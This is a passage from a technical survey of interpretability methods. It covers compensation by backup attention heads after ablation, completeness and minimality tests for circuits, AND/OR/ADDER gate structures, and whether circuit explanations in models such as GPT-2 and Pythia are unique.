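Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found stronger evidence of backups in GPT-2 Small. When they removed the three heads that contribute most to name completion, the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the preference fell by another 0.57, so the increase had been helping to preserve the model's preference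 for the right name.

To find such heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head's removal mattered before and after they removed the main three, and ranked heads by the increase. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. The figure dropped to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed blocks contained and not on the size of the disturbance.

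A circuit can therefore contain both backup components and opposing components. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a component that does nothing until the core fails.

These experiments on language models all measured answers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect also occurs for features inside the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down in Llama-3.1-8B, the opposing part of the next layer's output grew or shrank almost linearly.

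Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer almost completely reversed some of the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output and amplified others by about half. A sentiment direction could be in either group, which researchers can test by scaling one layer's sentiment output and measuring the concept score again after the next layer. The results may differ between models, since GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern.

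### Removing many components at once

If several components can do the same job, removing them together should reveal a dependence that removing them one at a time does not. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Removing two components together reveals compensation when one is a backup for the other, but not when one opposes the other. In the toy model with G, removing C alone lowers the total written along the direction by 3, and removing both lowers it by 6. In the version with E, removing both lowers it by 3, the same as removing C alone, because E writes nothing without C's signal.

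When researchers don't know which components are backups, they can remove many random combinations. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, did this with models that name the main object in a photograph. Blocking image information in one head at a time had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. So they blocked many heads at once, repeated this with different combinations, and fitted a linear regression:

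predicted logit = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and its coefficient θ is the head's estimated contribution. In all ten models, the regression explained more than 77% of the variation on average. Choosing heads by the regression's ranking, rather than by single removals, also reduced the number of heads needed to reproduce the answer and the number needed to destroy it.

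The drawback is that θ describes a damaged model. If we keep or remove each toy component at random with equal probability, C's coefficient is 2.25, lower than both its score and its removal loss, because A is missing half the time and C then has nothing to pass on. Removing fewer components would give C a different coefficient. The regression also has no terms for pairs of heads, so it can't identify which head backs up which. Kim and colleagues had to remove many more heads to destroy the answer than they had to keep to reproduce it, and the gap grew with model size. This suggests considerable redundancy that individual coefficients don't describe.

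### Holding later components fixed

We can also prevent compensation. If we remove C but hold E at its intact output, the loss rises from 3 to 6. Holding every later component fixed leaves only the direct effect, so the test becomes circular for a score in the raw stream.

Holding only some components fixed is more useful. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the right name in Pythia models of different sizes, aiming for a similar direct effect in each. They then prevented two groups of heads from responding: backups chosen on separate prompts, and heads that normally suppress the answer. The table gives the loss in logits.

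| Model | Direct effect removed | Loss, free response | Loss, backups held | Loss, both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, compensation slightly exceeded the removed effect, and most of it came from the suppressing heads. In the two larger models, preventing the compensating responses made the loss greater than the direct effect removed. Other components must therefore have been doing worse after the removal, with the backups offsetting some of this damage, so a removal can cause a greater loss than the direct effect alone.

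Holding heads' outputs fixed puts the model in a state that it wouldn't reach by itself, because those outputs no longer match their inputs. The result also depends on which heads the researchers hold. Rushing and Nanda suggest two milder controls. One is to freeze only the normalisation, which leaves out a response that the real model would have. The other is path patching, which sends the altered output along selected routes and so leaves out any route the researcher didn't think to include.

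### Reporting direct and total effects together

The simplest remedy is to let the other components change in response to the removal and to report the predicted loss beside the measured one, as in any removal test. For C, the difference between the two losses doesn't show whether E stopped opposing it or G took over, and a compensation of zero could result from two large changes that cancel.

It helps to break the net figure into parts. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, they attributed 0.32 of the 0.97 logits of compensation to reduced suppression, 0.51 to changes in all the other components, and about 0.14 to normalisation. This approach requires sorting the components into groups first, and each group's total can still contain changes that cancel.

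Compensation should also be reported separately for each model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at a direct effect of 0.5 logits and found that the 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored about 0.12. The larger model normally suppresses the answer less, so it has less suppression to release. They studied one task, but the difference is large enough that a compensation rate from GPT-2 Small or a small Pythia model shouldn't be used to correct a removal test on a larger model.

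## Whether the set is complete, minimal and unique

A set of components can reproduce the whole contrast and still leave out a backup that can perform the same function. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports this problem in its circuit for name completion in GPT-2 Small. Replacing the outputs of all the heads that normally copy the right name to the final token reduced the model's preference for that name by only 5%, because other heads took over. The paper concludes that faithfulness isn't enough to validate a circuit and adds two criteria, completeness and minimality.

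### Comparing the set and the model after the same loss

Completeness requires the selected set S to behave like the whole model even after both lose the same components. They measured it with the logit difference between two names, but the contrast works the same way. With m again standing for the contrast that the kept components produce, this difference should be small for every subset K of S:

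|m(S without K) − m(model without K)|

If K is empty, the formula measures faithfulness. If K is all of S, it measures what the rest of the model can do without S. The other subsets show whether S and the model depend on the same parts to the same degree.

Minimality requires every component v in S to make a difference in at least one situation. For each v, there must be some subset K of the other components that makes this difference large:

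|m(S without K) − m(S without K and v)|

The choice of K lets the test keep backup components in the set. In the version of the toy model with the backup G, which writes only after C is removed, removing G from the intact set changes nothing, so a test that removed one component at a time from that set would discard G. But if C has already been removed, removing G lowers the contrast from 7 to 4, so G belongs in the set.

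Which components belong in the set also depends on the target. D never affects the contrast, whatever K is, but it would belong if the target were the raw concept score and the replacement value were zero.

If no component read another's output, neither formula would require testing subsets. The first difference would always equal the total score of the components left out of S, and the second would always equal the size of v's own score. Testing subsets is therefore useful only for finding out how components depend on one another.

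The name-completion circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets. The researchers sampled K at random, by removing whole classes of similar heads, and with a greedy search that added heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible. Random subsets and whole classes gave small differences. The greedy search found differences of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original preference of 3.56, so the circuit isn't complete by the researchers' own definition.

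A simpler circuit, without the backups and the heads that write against the right name, came within 0.1 logits of the intact model, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large differences for both circuits. Because that search looks for the worst case among millions, its result is hard to interpret without knowing how a good circuit would score.

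Every head in the full circuit passed the minimality test, but the test was easy to pass. The smallest effect was about 1% of the model's preference, and the researchers could choose a different K for each head.

### Two pathways, either of which is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny model to show how a retention test can fail to pick out one explanation. The model has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two components, P and Q, that each copy it. Its output is 1 if either copy is 1, so the output always equals X.

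Keeping only P reproduces the output perfectly, and so does keeping only Q. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so each is sufficient but not necessary. Preferring the smallest set doesn't decide between them, because P and Q are equally small. The model is also symmetrical in P and Q, so any rule that treats them alike must leave them tied.

Setting P to a chosen value distinguishes between the tied sets. The table shows whether each set gives the same output as the full model. A component outside the set stays at 0, so trying to change it has no effect on the set's output.

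| Set kept | P left alone | P set to 1 | P set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Always | Always | Only if X is 0 |
| Q | Always | Only if X is 1 | Always |
| P and Q | Always | Always | Always |

Only the full pair matches the model in every column. The completeness criterion gives the same answer, since setting P to 0 amounts to removing it. When P is removed, the model still works, but a set that contained only P does nothing. The pair also meets the minimality criterion, because P matters once Q has been removed and Q matters once P has been removed. The two meanings of "minimal" therefore give different answers here. The smallest sufficient set has one component, while the complete set in which every member matters has two.

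For a concept direction, P and Q could be two heads that each signal a harsh word to a late MLP block, which writes negative sentiment if it receives either signal. The block gets all the direct credit. If the two heads instead wrote along the direction themselves, their outputs would add up in the raw score, and keeping one head would preserve only half the contrast. If the target were a probe's accuracy, which head to keep would again be ambiguous, because half the contrast may be enough to classify every prompt correctly.

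### Removing the whole set at once

Many later papers don't test subsets and instead call a set complete if removing all of it destroys the result. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), researchers adopted this test because they can try only a few of the possible subsets, which makes the estimate of completeness unreliable. Removing the whole set requires only one altered run per prompt.

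The shortcut would detect the missing pathway in the two-component model, since removing P leaves Q working. It fails if the two pathways share a source. Suppose an earlier component Z supplies X to both P and Q, and the selected set is Z and P. Keeping only the set reproduces the output, and removing it reduces the output to 0, because Q no longer receives anything. The set passes both tests perfectly even though it omits Q. Removing only P from both the set and the model reveals the omission, because the model can still produce the output through Q, which the set lacks.

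Real circuits can have this structure. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that backup heads in the name-completion circuit read from the same class of earlier heads as the main heads do. A set that contained those earlier heads could pass the whole-set test even if it included no backup heads.

### AND, OR and ADDER structures

The two-pathway model is an example of what Chen, Yang and colleagues call an OR gate. They describe circuits in terms of three ways in which a component can combine its inputs:

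- In an AND gate, the component responds only if all its inputs are present.
- In an OR gate, any one input is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own amount.

They built each gate in a one-layer transformer with two heads. The table shows the output with both heads intact, with one removed, and with one restored after both were removed.

| Gate | Both heads | One removed | One restored |
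|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Removing and restoring single inputs both reveal ADDER gates, but only removal reveals AND gates and only restoration reveals OR gates. This is another reason to run both tests on a concept direction. A gradient computed on the intact model also misses OR gates, because it measures each input's effect while the other is still present.

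The gates also explain why faithfulness and whole-set removal can miss components. A set needs only one input from each OR gate to be faithful, and only one from each AND gate for its removal to destroy the result. For example, if an MLP block writes negative sentiment only when one head signals "not" and another signals "good", removing either head stops it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues combined removal and restoration in three automated search methods and applied them to GPT-2 Small. They classified connections found only by removal as AND gates, those found only by restoration as OR gates, and those found by both as ADDER gates. In the name-completion task, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, and the AND gates joined heads with different functions.

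The combined circuits were also more consistent across runs of Edge Pruning, one of the search methods, whose results vary with the random starting point. For circuits of 5,000 connections on name completion, two runs disagreed on about 510 fewer connections on average when the search used both interventions. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by removal alone, but the two kinds were about equally faithful. A faithfulness score would therefore give little sign that the circuits found by removal alone had left out half of an OR gate.

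The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the removal search keeps many more than the restoration search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the removal list and be mislabeled AND. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore kept the two lists the same length, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee that every label is right.

The paper also treats any circuit as a combination of these gates. None of the gates has a negative input, so they don't suit components that oppose the result, such as E in the toy model. For a score in the raw stream, components that write directly to the readout always form an ADDER, because the score is a sum. AND and OR gates can occur only earlier, among the components that determine what the direct writers receive.

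### Statistical tests

The completeness and minimality formulas don't specify how small or large a difference has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced these judgements with statistical tests. Three of the tests check whether a circuit is ideal:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
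- **Independence:** After researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the intact model's score.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one.

The minimality test compares each connection in the original circuit with irrelevant connections, created by adding a random path to the circuit and removing one connection from that path. A connection from the original circuit fails only if there is strong evidence that more than a tenth of the irrelevant connections have an effect at least as large, so it passes in doubtful cases. This threshold is much better than a fixed 1%, and it would work for a concept direction too.

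They tested two small transformers compiled from known programs and four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
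| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last result is unclear because the circuit is listed as minimal in the paper's main table, but fewer than half its connections had a significant effect according to an appendix. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the circuit that chooses a later year, and about 20% of those in the name-completion circuit, without making either less faithful.

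The equivalence test counts how often a circuit beats the model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail, and one with large errors in both directions could pass. The name-completion circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3% to 10%.

Passing any of the three tests means only that the data didn't reveal a failure, so passing is easier with less data. The repeated-sequence circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of just 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real failures.

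Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from the whole model, which let them overlap with the circuit under test, removing the code-documentation circuit no longer did notably more damage. In the name-completion and later-years tasks, replacing the circuit with values from other prompts did more damage than replacing the entire model. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros, which is another sign that a large removal loss can come from the replacement value.

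*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on copies of the model with random weights. In its experiment, sentiment probes trained on BERT beat guessing at every layer, but their results did not differ significantly at any layer from those of probes trained on 100 randomised copies. A set of components could therefore be complete and minimal for a sentiment direction that does not depend on anything the model learned.

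### How many sets can work

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted every explanation that passed the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

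The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but no network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These numbers overstate how many distinct mechanisms each network contains. A circuit counted as perfect if its answers were right, even if its exact outputs differed from the network's. The search also kept circuits with unnecessary parts and didn't check whether they still matched the network after further removals, the completeness test that ruled out P and Q as separate explanations. Méloux and colleagues still show that accuracy alone can't identify the mechanism, and that preferring the sparsest circuit doesn't solve the problem.

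Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested language models directly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had shown that removing 18 neurons made a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". This inspired Yavuz to ask how many such neurons are needed and whether removing others would have the same effect.

The main experiment used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This switched the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing random neurons never did.

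Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subset that reversed the preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed it.

Finding two separate subsets doesn't prove that the model has two redundant pathways. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were close to additive, so a simple sum can explain much of the result. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the preference for the right answer by 1 logit. If the original preference is 3.5 logits, any four neurons reverse it, and we can choose three non-overlapping groups of four. If it is 6.5, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two.

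The data fit this account. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases where the original preference was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is exploratory. Still, it suggests that the apparent redundancy often comes from checking whether the answer changed instead of measuring how much the contrast changed. Measuring the contrast would show that each subset supplies only part of the total.

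Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group with several interchangeable subsets may still carry no information about the question. Zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B lowered its preference for the right capital city by 27%, and separate subsets each produced at least half of that effect in 8 of 10 questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Like D in the toy model, the neurons wrote nearly the same thing for each question.

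### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits can look different while doing the same computation. Its experiments used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. The researchers used five word sets to vary how common the words were, and searched for a circuit three times per set in each of five Pythia models. The 75 circuits differed in their connections, and those for rare words were larger.

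The differences between the circuits found for rare and common words had little effect on performance. Connections that the search found only for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also indicated that the activations were interchangeable. Even repeated searches on words of the same frequency returned different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself.

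Finding no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the same analysis correctly found different mechanisms in those six. This makes the null result on copying credible, although the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. The tests also didn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

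This non-uniqueness is milder than in the two-pathway model because most of the circuits contain the same essential connections and differ in what else the search kept. Yavuz also describes *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found several faithful circuits with different structures for the same task. One was extremely sparse, and no single connection in it was indispensable.

Some evidence also suggests that the circuits for a task aren't all interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* discusses work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced name completion prompt by prompt and found that different sentence templates produced different families of circuits. The same head could carry different signals in different templates, even when its general role stayed the same. But changing the template can change the problem the model has to solve, and Franco and colleagues didn't test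 whether a circuit from one family worked on prompts from another.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran that kind of test. It used a gradient-based method to find circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections for several versions of name completion. The circuit found from prompts with the names in one order had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the order reversed. The circuit found from the reversed prompts scored 0.12 on those prompts and −0.25 on the first set. Both circuits did better on the reversed prompts, so the scores depended more on the test prompts than on which prompts were used to find the circuit. Circuits that perform this badly on their own prompts can't show whether the model uses a separate mechanism for each version.

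To argue that two circuits reflect different mechanisms, a researcher should show that each works on its own prompts, that it works less well on the other's, and that this gap is larger than the gap between repeated searches on the same prompts. For a concept direction, the researcher could find one set of components on film reviews and another on restaurant complaints, then measure how much of each contrast each set retains.

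### Whether one sufficient set is an explanation

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. On this view, an engineer who wants to make replies more cheerful needs only one set of components that reliably does it. The opposing view is that a network implements one particular algorithm, and an explanation should identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favors the pragmatic view but points out that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. If the evidence can't rule them out, the paper recommends reporting all the sets that fit instead of picking one.

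The pragmatic answer works for adding a concept but not for removing one. In the two-pathway model, you can insert a signal at P, but deleting P leaves the output unchanged. An engineer trying to stop a model from representing toxicity would have to find the other pathway too. Anyone monitoring P to detect when the output is 1 would also have to find it, since Q might produce that output alone on new inputs.

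A concept direction makes it easier to identify which components contribute directly. For a score in the raw stream, these contributions are uniquely determined once the researcher has fixed the direction, the prompts and the way of dividing the model into components. Several sets of heads may each add up to 90% of the contrast, but this ambiguity comes from the cut-off and disappears if the researcher publishes every component's attribution score. It is harder to determine what supplies those heads with the concept, because OR gates and shared sources can hide alternatives.

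One sufficient set is enough to show one way the model can produce the contrast. It doesn't establish that the model has no other way, or that the set contains everything the model normally uses. To support either claim, a researcher should repeat the search from different starting points, report which components appear every time, and remove parts of the set from both the set and the full model to look for pathways the search missed.
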